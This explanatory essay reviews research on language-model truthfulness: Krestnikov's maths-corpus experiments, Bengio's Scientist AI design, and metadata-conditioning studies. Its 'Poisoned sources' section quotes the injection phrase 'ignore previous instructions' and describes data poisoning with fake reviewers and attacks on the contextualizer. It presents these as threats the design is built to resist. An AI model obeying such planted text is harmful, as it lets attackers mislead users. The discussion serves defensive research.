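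When the data contained a truthful group, probes were better at predicting whether the model's next answer would be true. In a similar test with seven agents, including a truthful group also led the model to predict correctly that a truthful agent would be truthful about an operator that agent had never used in the data. Without a truthful group, the model predicted this agent's behaviour incorrectly, because the most similar agent in the data was untruthful about that operator.

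The activations contained both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking, so the persona seems to select between answers the model has already computed. But the model could not have learned from the equations which group was right, which is the identification problem again.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Personas depend on cues about who is speaking. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text without those cues, in which correct and incorrect answers were equally common. The main corpus had 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect step-by-step solution in the same format. In one version, the incorrect solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the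 same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test for a preference compares the probabilities a model gives to the correct solution and one wrong solution. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4 per cent of pairs. Most of this apparent preference for truth comes from the way the test works. The error generator could have produced an average of 12 wrong solutions to each problem. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent, so the correct solution wins every pair even though the model has no preference for correct answers.

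Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model with no preference for correct solutions, which only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, scores 50 per cent however many wrong solutions there are. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0 per cent with random errors, so the preference was real but only 9 points above this baseline, compared with 37 for pairwise accuracy. The score on a second corpus was 59.4 per cent. Smaller models scored below 50 per cent on the main corpus, partly because they assigned probability to solutions that never occurred in training.

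When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution 48.8 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected with no preference. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter texts tend to be more probable.

Pairwise comparisons can be misleading. In another experiment, replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the smallest model's pairwise accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48 per cent.

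A model can still answer more accurately when the errors in its training text vary. If it gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent and each of 12 wrong ones 4 per cent, it will always be right when it outputs its most probable answer. *Transcendence* (2024) compares this to a majority vote among the experts the model imitates, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions by choosing the most probable token at each step, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for the one trained on consistent errors.

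Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumbered them four to one. They received 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent expected from their frequency alone.

### Errors that a model can predict

A consistent rule also makes errors predictable. To study this more directly, Krestnikov fixed the list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and varied how answers were selected from it for the corpus. The table gives the correct answer's share on new problems, with a null value of between 50 and 51.3 per cent.

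| What determined the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Two digits in the problem | 49.2% | Not tested |
| One digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The errors in the second row also follow a fixed rule, but the models never learned it, and the result was about the same as for random errors. The share fell only when the models could at least partly learn which error to expect. So the share seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error, rather than on whether a rule exists.

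In the one-digit case, the models at 474 million parameters still favoured the correct answer, by 65 per cent to 35, when Krestnikov compared it only with the error they had learned to expect. They may have become less sure of the correct answer and spread more probability over the other errors. The saved results aren't enough to confirm this, and the models trained on different problems in each condition, so they may also have differed in how well they learned arithmetic.

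Models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution scored 55.6 per cent against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one wrong answer, and the solutions matched in length, so neither of the earlier distortions explains the result.

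Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. Perhaps the correct steps around the error are evidence against the false rule. In a related experiment, adding cross-checks to problems with consistent errors raised the smallest model's pairwise accuracy from 47 to 71 per cent, but Krestnikov did not measure the share there.

### What is true and what sounds true

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining). They showed each checkpoint a list of obviously true or obviously false claims, marked as such, including the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and about common misconceptions, such as that frogs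 are reptiles.

The obvious examples in the prompt fit two rules equally well: answer "true" if the claim is true, or answer "true" if it sounds true. The test shows which rule a model picks up when nothing in the prompt decides between them. The checkpoints switched back and forth between the two rules, even though overall prediction error and scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. If one checkpoint correctly judges claims for which the rules give different answers and a later one gets them wrong, the explanation can't be that the model never learned the facts.

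Ordinary fluctuation between training steps doesn't seem to explain the switching either, since one more step hardly changed the answers across the set of tests that includes this one. Wen and colleagues conjecture that shallow and more general mechanisms compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. Larger models followed the general rule more often across these tests, but they also kept switching. A model can therefore be able to tell truth from plausibility and still answer according to plausibility, depending on when its pretraining stopped.

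### From small corpora to the web

Scattered errors partly cancel because no single wrong answer is probable enough to rival the right one. Popular misconceptions are more like Krestnikov's consistent false rules, and a misconception can be more common than its correction. The smallest model preferred a false rule in 72 per cent of pairs when that rule accounted for 60 per cent of the solutions instead of half, and in 90 per cent of pairs when it accounted for 80 per cent.

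Repetition within a prompt has a similar effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the 9-point preference is not an estimate of what web-scale training would produce. The measurement requires a complete list of possible wrong answers, which is rarely available for ordinary text. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs that each contained a single name and had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even a model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the true version less than 6 per cent of the total probability, so the measurement could not be used to judge preference. A simpler test, which compared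 true and false paragraphs in pairs, did work on Wikipedia text. When half the paragraphs consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, models favoured the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

The web also contains clues to what is true that these corpora leave out. A writer's style can indicate how reliable they are, and a false claim about the world may conflict with many other facts, whereas a false rule for expanding brackets may conflict with very few. Such clues could give truth an advantage that was missing from the training of Krestnikov's models, although copied and shared mistakes would reduce it. Experiments on a few thousand maths problems show that a consistent falsehood can compete with the truth when the two are equally common, but they can't show how often the web's other evidence would lead a model to favour the truth.

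## How does the Scientist AI design separate claims from facts?

Scientist AI is a design for a system that estimates how probable statements are, instead of continuing text as a person would. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is developing it at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in 2025. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed an AI that learns to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it and could then check the actions of less trustworthy systems. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the design mathematically.

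The Scientist AI design starts from the fact that when somebody makes a false claim, it is still true that they made it. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't. Developers can therefore turn unreliable text into reliable records of who wrote what, and train a system to infer from those records what is true.

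### Rewriting the sources

Suppose a gadget website, possibly run by a phone's seller, says "The battery lasts a week." An ordinary language model trains on those words unchanged. In the Scientist AI design, the contextualization stage first rewrites them as something like "The gadget website stated on 3 May 2026: 'The battery lasts a week.'" This record, called a communication act, includes the source, place of publication and date. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* used an older name for this stage, "truthification", because every record it produces should be true.

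A small part of the data is written in factual syntax, which the design reserves for direct measurements, the output of executed programs, and proven statements. If a test rig drains the phone and logs that it shut down after 31 hours, the log can be a factual record. A magazine article about the same test is a communication act. A claim in a scientific paper is also a communication act, because contextualization treats a statement as one unless a measurement or proof is available.

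Factual syntax can also express a hypothesis. Writing "The battery lasts a week" in this syntax shows that the sentence is about the battery rather than about what a website said, but not that it is true. The sentence may be a latent variable whose truth nobody has established.

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization has to achieve but give no completed algorithm for it, and their examples show how hard it is to separate claims from facts. They offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many observations rather than a measurement. Elsewhere they treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, he suggested a rough prototype in which language models would pick out the verified facts, starting with things that 99.9 per cent of people would agree on. Bengio said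 that was the plan, but he was answering a longer suggestion and may not have meant to endorse choosing facts by agreement. Doing so would teach the system that factual syntax marks whatever nearly everyone accepts.

A false claim does far more harm when it is recorded as a fact than when it is recorded as a communication act. The mathematics assumes that every record in the dataset is true. If "The battery lasts a week" were recorded as a fact, its probability would be 1, and no later measurement could lower it. Recorded as a communication act, the same sentence is only weak evidence about the battery. Bengio and colleagues expect false claims to be recorded as facts on rare occasions, and suggest checking the data for suspicious records and having the system decline to answer more often.

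### Predicting and explaining

The next stage trains a neural network called the Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs a probability Q(y | x), which should approximate the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n contextualized records, and P_0 is the prior, which should be broad and might favour causal explanations with short descriptions. Training reduces an objective J that reaches zero only when Q matches P_n on every query. Bengio and colleagues set out the conditions J must meet but don't commit to one formula. One condition is that training must not reward the Predictor for anything that happens after someone receives its answer. This rules out rewards based on users' ratings, as in RLHF.

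No record in the data states whether the battery really lasts a week, so training needs some other way to reach that question. It uses a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone asserts x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among them. For the website's claim, it might also propose that the writer is selling the phone. The Predictor then judges how probable these statements are. (Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the estimator and the generator.)

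In the earlier battery example, the claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and the writer is equally likely to be a careful reviewer or a salesperson. This gives four possible explanations, since the claim could be true or false with either writer.

| Explanation | Probability before reading the claim | Chance that the writer makes the claim | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery lasts a week, careful reviewer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
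| Battery lasts a week, salesperson | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Battery doesn't last a week, careful reviewer | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Battery doesn't last a week, salesperson | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The leading explanation is that the battery doesn't last a week and the writer is selling it. The claim itself has a probability of 0.14. A real Predictor couldn't consider every possible explanation, so the design has it average over a few that the Explainer generates.

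These probabilities have to be consistent. If the battery lasts a week, the writer makes the claim with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.6, the average for the two kinds of writer. The Predictor gives the battery a 0.1 probability of lasting a week, so it should have given the website's statement a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. If it gave some other figure, the objective would penalise the inconsistency, and training would adjust the probabilities, including the one for the battery. Training can therefore change the Predictor's estimate for a fact that nobody has checked.

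The test rig's log records a shutdown after 31 hours. If such a shutdown is 50 times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, adding the log to the evidence lowers the odds on the claim from 1:6 to 1:300, a probability of about 0.003.

Fornasiere and colleagues discuss an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. They expect an ordinary model to learn that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who say so, "without necessarily" coming to agree with them. It could still come to agree, because a source label doesn't by itself show whether the sites making a claim copied one another. The Predictor has to infer that, and the names and dates in the records can help.

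### Asking in factual syntax

A user who wants to know about the battery enters "The battery lasts a week" in factual syntax and gets a probability of 0.14, or 0.003 if the data include the test. If the user asks whether the seller's next advertisement will state that the battery lasts a week, the probability is above 0.9. The same Predictor gives both answers, and both can be right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model gives only the second kind of answer, about what some person would say.

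Contextualized data still contain the information needed for imitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking how probable it is that a text continues with a given word. But the user no longer has to rely on that prediction to find out about the battery.

But factual syntax alone doesn't exclude other people's opinions. "An expert reviewer would say that the battery lasts a week" is also a statement about the world, and a user who enters it will get an estimate of expert opinion. To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would limit public users to factual syntax and also block questions about what agents would do. They give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

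A layer of ordinary code between the Predictor and the user can withhold an answer. It queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of some harm that people have specified, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large.

### Why facts might explain more than opinions

This separation depends on the Predictor using its factual statements to represent facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models that fit best will typically give facts a central role. Their main reason is that one fact can economically explain many reports.

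Suppose 100 people independently report on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and each person has a 90 per cent chance of being right. A predictor that treats every report as a separate coin toss needs 100 bits to describe them. A predictor that uses a shared fact needs 1 bit for the fact and about 0.47 bits for each report, or roughly 48 bits in all. Facts also constrain one another, whereas records of what two people said can both be true even if the people contradict each other.

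But the saving is just as large if the shared variable is "people accept this". Acceptance is also more directly connected to the reports, because facts usually influence what people write by influencing what they believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model containing facts will do better than one that treats communication acts as having no deeper cause. That is probably right, but this comparison leaves out a model in which widely shared beliefs explain what people say.

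Representing truth separately from acceptance saves bits when several observations depend on the same fact. If 95 per cent of accepted claims are true, encoding the result of one perfect measurement from acceptance alone takes 0.29 bits on average. Adding a variable for truth saves nothing in this case, because specifying its value also takes 0.29 bits. If five measurements depend on the same fact, encoding them from acceptance alone, one by one, takes 1.43 bits in total, while the truth variable still takes 0.29. This argument for a separate truth variable is therefore good for phone batteries and planetary orbits, where many observations bear on one fact, but much weaker for subjects in which nearly all the evidence is what people say.

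Bengio and colleagues say their expectation is an assumption that needs empirical validation before anyone relies on factual syntax in subjects without verified facts. They suggest inspecting the statements the Explainer proposes and comparing how the Predictor answers factual and communication-act questions about the same claim.

### Subjects with few verified facts

Most writing about history, politics and people's motives comes with no proof or measurement, so the Predictor might encounter factual syntax mainly in physics and mathematics and never learn to use it elsewhere. The main reply to this objection is that the required statement "x is true" gives the Predictor practice with factual syntax in every subject where people make claims. When a historian asserts that a minister lied, for example, the Predictor has to estimate whether the minister lied as well as whether the historian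 would say so. Bengio and colleagues also expect meaning to carry over between subjects because they share words and grammar.

Practice doesn't guarantee the answers are right. A Predictor that swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout would also give the website's statement a probability of 0.63, so it would pass the same consistency check. Something has to connect the sentence to facts the system has learned independently. For batteries, measurements of other phones could provide that connection. For a minister's private motives, the connection is much less direct and depends largely on whether words such as "lied" keep the meaning they have in better-documented cases.

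### Does naming a variable fix its meaning?

A complete reversal is an extreme case. More likely, the meaning of a factual statement would drift toward "people accept this" or "a careful observer would conclude this". That would recreate the human simulator from the eliciting latent knowledge problem, which reports what a person would conclude.

One cause of this failure is that a conventional answer key repeats Anna's mistake about the repainted cup. The design does remove that cause, because contextualized data instead records "Anna said the cup is blue", which is true. The Predictor can give that record a high probability and "The cup is blue" a low one without penalty, so it has no incentive to copy Anna's mistake into its factual answers.

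Training may not reward the Predictor for getting the colour right either. Factual records are supposed to contain only what someone has measured, computed or proved, and on those questions a careful checker would conclude the truth. A Predictor that read factual syntax as "what a careful checker would conclude" could therefore fit all of these records perfectly. The direct translator and the human simulator are tied in the same way, since both fit the training data equally well.

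Bengio and colleagues expect two features of language to help. The words "The cup is blue" appear both inside Anna's statement and as a hypothesis about the cup, so giving them one meaning is simpler for the network. That meaning also has to work in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and they argue that a hidden second meaning would make the data harder to compress. This is a good argument against strange meanings, but it is less effective against reading the words as "a careful observer would conclude that the cup is blue", because that meaning is short, familiar and nearly always fits.

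Named variables also make it possible to represent accepted opinion separately from fact. The Predictor can assign one probability to "The cup is blue" and another to "Most people believe the cup is blue". If the two probabilities match even in cases where opinion and evidence diverge, a tester can see that something is wrong. A tester can't make this comparison with the unnamed internal variables of the original problem. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a statement of it. These tests work only where the tester knows the truth or has strong evidence that accepted opinion is wrong.

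Names don't solve the problem of the two reporters, but they make it easier to test. Instead of finding a belief somewhere inside a network, researchers have to make sure that an English sentence keeps its ordinary meaning. When asked at his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio picked drift in these meanings. He had arguments that drift shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking the variables' meanings against a normal language model's interpretation of them. That could catch bizarre readings, but a normal model may itself confuse what is true with what people usually say, in which case the check would miss the drift that matters most here.

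### Contested claims

Some sentences may not be true or false. Bengio and colleagues would turn "Red is the best color" into a record that a particular person said it. They treat "torture is wrong" the same way, since people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree that somebody made one. They don't promise that the system will converge to moral truth, and they restrict their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

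This lets the system record a moral claim without endorsing or rejecting it. But when the Explainer accounts for the record, it must include "x is true" if x is a claim about the world, so a person or program has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is such a claim. The paper leaves that decision to contextualization, which makes a philosophical dispute a choice about how to process data.

### Poisoned sources

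An attacker could publish false pages in the hope that the system will train on them. Contextualization limits the damage, since each page is evidence only that its source published it. The system likewise treats hidden instructions in a page, such as "ignore previous instructions", as a record that someone wrote those words, not as a command to follow. In the talk, Bengio added that developers would have to secure the pipeline, for example by making sure that text attributed to a web page came from that page.

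Fake sources can mislead the Predictor even when their claims are correctly labeled as claims. In the battery example, five invented reviewers who passed for careful and independent ones would raise the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.96. The Predictor could resist this only if it considered a coordinated campaign a plausible explanation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out attacks that systematically change the training data or target the contextualizer. Attacks on the contextualizer are more dangerous because they could put a false sentence in factual syntax, which would give it a probability of 1.

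### Knowledge that the system can't put into words

A network may also have learned something that none of the Explainer's statements express. Bengio and colleagues say the design only partly addresses this. Its two checks cover only knowledge that is put into words. First, a user can ask about a sentence that expresses the knowledge. Second, the Explainer's statements feed into the final probability, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion should violate the consistency conditions and raise the training loss.

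In his talk, Bengio proposes the more modest goal of a system that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It might say "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but with enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be reliable. This may be enough for vetting dangerous actions, because the system can refuse whenever it is unsure. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. The confident answers are also reliable only if factual sentences have kept their meaning, so this approach doesn't solve the problem of drift.

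### Can records reveal causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that a system can't learn what causes what from associations alone, however much data it has. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. To find out which, the post argues, the system must either act on the world or start with assumptions about causes. This matters for the battery claim because the Predictor is supposed to learn that facts lead to beliefs and beliefs to statements.

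A reply to the post points out that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. Bengio and colleagues build the order of events into their causal models, and their data would include the results of experiments people have run, so the objection is less serious than it would be for a system that had only correlations to learn from. But a system that trusts people's causal language would also adopt the mistakes about causes that most people share.

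### What the mathematics establishes

Bengio and colleagues use the words "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements. One such result concerns overconfidence. The Predictor fails in this sense if it gives a statement a probability Q above 0.95 when the posterior P_n is below 0.90, or a Q below 0.05 when P_n is above 0.10. In every failure, Q and P_n differ by more than 0.05. If training brings Q ever closer to P_n on all but a vanishing share of the questions users ask, failures must therefore become vanishingly rare.

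The proof is correct, but it assumes convergence in the limit of unlimited training, so it doesn't show how often a Predictor of a given size will be overconfident. Another asymptotic result is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor can approach an ideal posterior's probabilities for statements that the system could in principle deduce from its data.

Most interesting statements can't be settled by deduction, so the paper also considers statements about their probabilities. "The posterior probability that the battery lasts a week is between 0.10 and 0.20" is definitely true or false, given the data and the prior. If we know the Predictor's error is at most 0.03, its answer of 0.14 shows that this statement is true. The paper leaves how to measure the error caused by limited computing power for future work.

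All of these results compare the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the world. When Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, they mean that its answers are meant to reflect only the posterior. If the prior is poor or the records are misleading, an honest Predictor will be wrong along with the posterior. To conclude that honest answers are also true, they require that some causal model in the system's vocabulary describes the world correctly, that the data become informative enough to reveal what observation can show, and that nobody has selected the data to mislead. They also need the two unproved assumptions that facts dominate the explanations and that sentences keep their intended meaning.

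The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but neither can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not rule out a Predictor that confuses truth with accepted opinion about batteries.

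### From design to experiment

The guarantees apply to a Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that further training an existing language model would lose them but was still worth trying, because experiments might show that it improves honesty without reducing ability. LawZero also planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. None of these accounts includes results on how truthful a trained Predictor is. For now, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary language models trained on text with source labels.

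## Do source labels in training data make a model more truthful?

A source label can be as simple as a web address placed before a document. It identifies the publisher but doesn't rate the text's reliability or truth, and it leaves the text unchanged. A model trained with source labels therefore still learns to write "The battery lasts a week" when given the address. The Scientist AI design would instead turn that sentence into a record that a website made the claim.

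Training with labels still rewards only the prediction of text, but a label could help a model that estimates whether claims are true as part of making its predictions. In the battery example, the claim was evidence only if the careful reviewer wrote it rather than the salesperson, and a label could show which of them did. Labels also record who gave each answer, information that Dawid and Skene had and that plain web text often lacks.

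### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested web addresses as source labels in training data for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They point out that web pages about Tim Cook of Apple range from biographies to a meme that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and that ordinary training treats them alike. They call their method Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo).

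For the first 90 per cent of training with MeCo, each document follows a line giving its site's address, such as Wikipedia's. The model's input includes this line, but training scores only its predictions of the document's words. For the last 10 per cent, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without addresses, because users won't normally supply them. On ten tests with no addresses in the questions, a model that skipped the cooldown averaged 50.3 per cent, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model and 56.7 for one trained with MeCo, including the cooldown.

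The ten tests mostly cover general knowledge and common sense. A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, had the same average score as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, so it needed 33 per cent less data. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. When they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run on different data, the average score hardly changed, but this doesn't show how much a complete rerun would vary.

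This saving doesn't show that the model learned which sites to trust. Replacing each site's address with a random string, the same for all its pages, gave the same average of 56.7. The model could still have learned how reliable each site was from the pages that shared its string. But labels describing only a document's content, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by grouping similar documents. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may simply organise what it learns better without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

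### Supplying an address with the question

A user can also put a web address before a question, which prompts the model to continue as that site would. Gao and colleagues measured three effects of doing this.

Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as a fact-quiz site for science questions, raised average accuracy only slightly, from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent for the MeCo model and by 0.1 percentage points for the ordinary model. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a common-sense test, the address of the trivia site Fact Monster raised the MeCo model's score from 54.7 to 60.9 per cent, while that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. Fact Monster may be more reliable than 4chan, but its pages also look more like quiz questions with answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

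Toxic output fell much more. Each model wrote 4,096 pieces of text, which a classifier scored for insults, obscenity and other toxic language. With Wikipedia's address in front, the MeCo model's toxicity was several times lower than that of the ordinary model without an address. This is a useful result about tone, but it doesn't show that the model is more truthful, because a politely worded falsehood would also get a good score.

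TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy with questions about common misconceptions. An invented fact-checking address raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1 per cent. It also raised the score of the ordinary model, which had never trained with labels, from 35.2 to 37.1 per cent. The address therefore seems to work like the earlier prompt about Professor Smith, by suggesting a careful speaker, and there is no sign that labelled training made it work better.

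A reputable web address doesn't prevent false statements either. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) strengthened the influence of labels by calculating the model's scores for each next word with and without the label, then multiplying the difference by a chosen factor. Given the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, and the words "Paris is known for", their model generated text crediting the city with the discovery of insulin and X-rays, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. With the label for a personal fashion blog, and its influence doubled, the model generated text saying that Julius Caesar's assassins had objected to "his taste in makeup". In both cases the label changed the subject and style to suit the supposed source but did not make the text accurate.

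### Which labels help, and when

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also compared three kinds of label in training: the page's full web address, a score for how educational it was, and its topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the final average score of a model trained without labels. Topic labels were useful for steering what the model wrote about.

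They could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version of MeCo averaged 46.7 per cent on nine tests, the same as ordinary training. Their own method, which mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, reached 47.8 per cent. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain why they did not find MeCo's gain.

*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), changed the conclusion about which labels work. The original quality scores took only three values in the training data. Scores about ten times finer saved as much training as web addresses did, and detailed topic labels also helped. The speedup seems to depend on how finely a label divides up the documents. The quality scores came from a program trained to imitate a language model's ratings of educational value, not accuracy, so a well-organised lesson that teaches a misconception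 could still score highly.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the gain from addresses also depended on the length of the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, labelled training raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 per cent. With no examples, it raised the average from 46.7 to 46.9 per cent.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues reproduced this dependence in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using an artificial language with 32 possible grammars. A label could identify the grammar behind each training text, but the test texts had no labels. Given the first five symbols of a text, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while a model trained with full labels on half of its texts never did. Given 25 symbols, the two models succeeded 82 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively.

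Probes on the models' activations suggested why. After five symbols, the labelled model's activations contained almost no information about which grammar the text followed. It had learned to get this information from the label. Without the label, it needed much more text than the other model to work out the grammar, though it caught up on longer texts.

If the same thing happened with real sources, labels could make a model worse at recognising the kind of writer from a sentence or two. That would matter for chatbots, because most questions to them are short and carry no label. The evidence from real text is more encouraging, though it concerns longer passages. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues probed their models on documents cut off at 100 tokens and found that training with web addresses made the activations more informative about both authorship and educational quality.

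Developers already use such labels to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training text to use data more efficiently and speed up training.

### The right answer for a place

Some labels help a model choose between conflicting answers. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of asking when the school year starts. "September" is right in the United States but wrong in Japan, and a model may have learned both countries' dates without learning which date belongs to which country.

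Researchers trained some models from scratch on English-language news with the address, country and continent before each article, and others on the same articles without these labels. They then asked 1,700 questions, each with different answers for two countries. The questions didn't name a country, which the prompt supplied separately. A model succeeded on a pair if its relative scores for the two answers changed to suit each country.

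| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

The models in both columns were given the country with the question, so the difference between the columns comes from training. That difference is real but small, and most of the successes at 3 billion parameters didn't require labelled training. Labels also couldn't make up for missing data. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent's news out of training, predictions of text from that continent got worse whatever labels they supplied.

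Choosing the right local answer is a different problem from working out which source is right. The American and Japanese answers about the school year don't contradict each other, because they concern different school systems, and the country label specifies which system the question is about. But if two websites disagree about how long the same phone's battery lasts, at most one is right, and labeling each answer with the site's address doesn't change the question.

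A model could therefore get a perfect score on the MAPLE test by imitating its sources. If it has learned what Japanese newspapers write about Japanese schools, it will usually give the correct answer for Japan. The same skill would lead it to say the Earth is flat whenever a flat-earth website's address appeared. Switching answers is correct only when the label changes which fact the question is about, rather than just who is speaking.

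### Models that name their sources

A model can also be trained to produce source labels, so that users can see where an answer came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier built from the surnames of the people in it. They then used half the documents to train the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the supporting document after each answer. They tested the model on the other half.

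When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model associated it with the document as a whole and could rarely produce it for a single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better but made the training text about 80 per cent longer. With repetition, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and when its answer was right, its first choice of document was correct 47.3 per cent of the time. *Cite Pretrain (2025)* later improved on passive exposure to identifiers by giving the model explicit exercises in linking each identifier to its document's contents, which raised citation precision and recall by up to 32 points.

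Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, got much higher success rates on a coarser task, naming the dataset an answer came from rather than the document. Every training example has an ordinary version and a version that starts with a debugging marker and ends with the dataset's tag. Developers can then add the marker to a question to see the tag, while other users see only the answer.

Mo and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including medical questions, harmful requests and TruthfulQA. On held-out questions, both models named the right dataset about 96 per cent of the time. A separate, smaller program trained to classify the finished answers did slightly better, at about 98 per cent. But when the answer was just the letter of a multiple-choice option, outside methods like this failed, while the models could still usually name the dataset. Developers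 could also make the models refuse nearly all questions related to a dataset, and almost no others, by naming it in the prompt.

### Attribution without disbelief

One of the five datasets, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Mo and colleagues wrote new questions that combined facts from different entries, and the models gave the right dataset tag every time. In their example, the question is which award the Chilean crime writer Jaime Vasquez received, and the answer is the Edgar Allan Poe Award for Best Fact Crime, followed by the tag for TOFU. The attribution is correct, but the answer is false because Vasquez doesn't exist.

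This answer doesn't show whether the model treats Vasquez as real. The tag would be the same whether the model would use the award in a list of Chilean prize-winners or drop the claim as soon as someone questioned it. People can likewise remember correctly where they read about the award and either believe it, if the source was a newspaper, or disbelieve it, if it was a novel.

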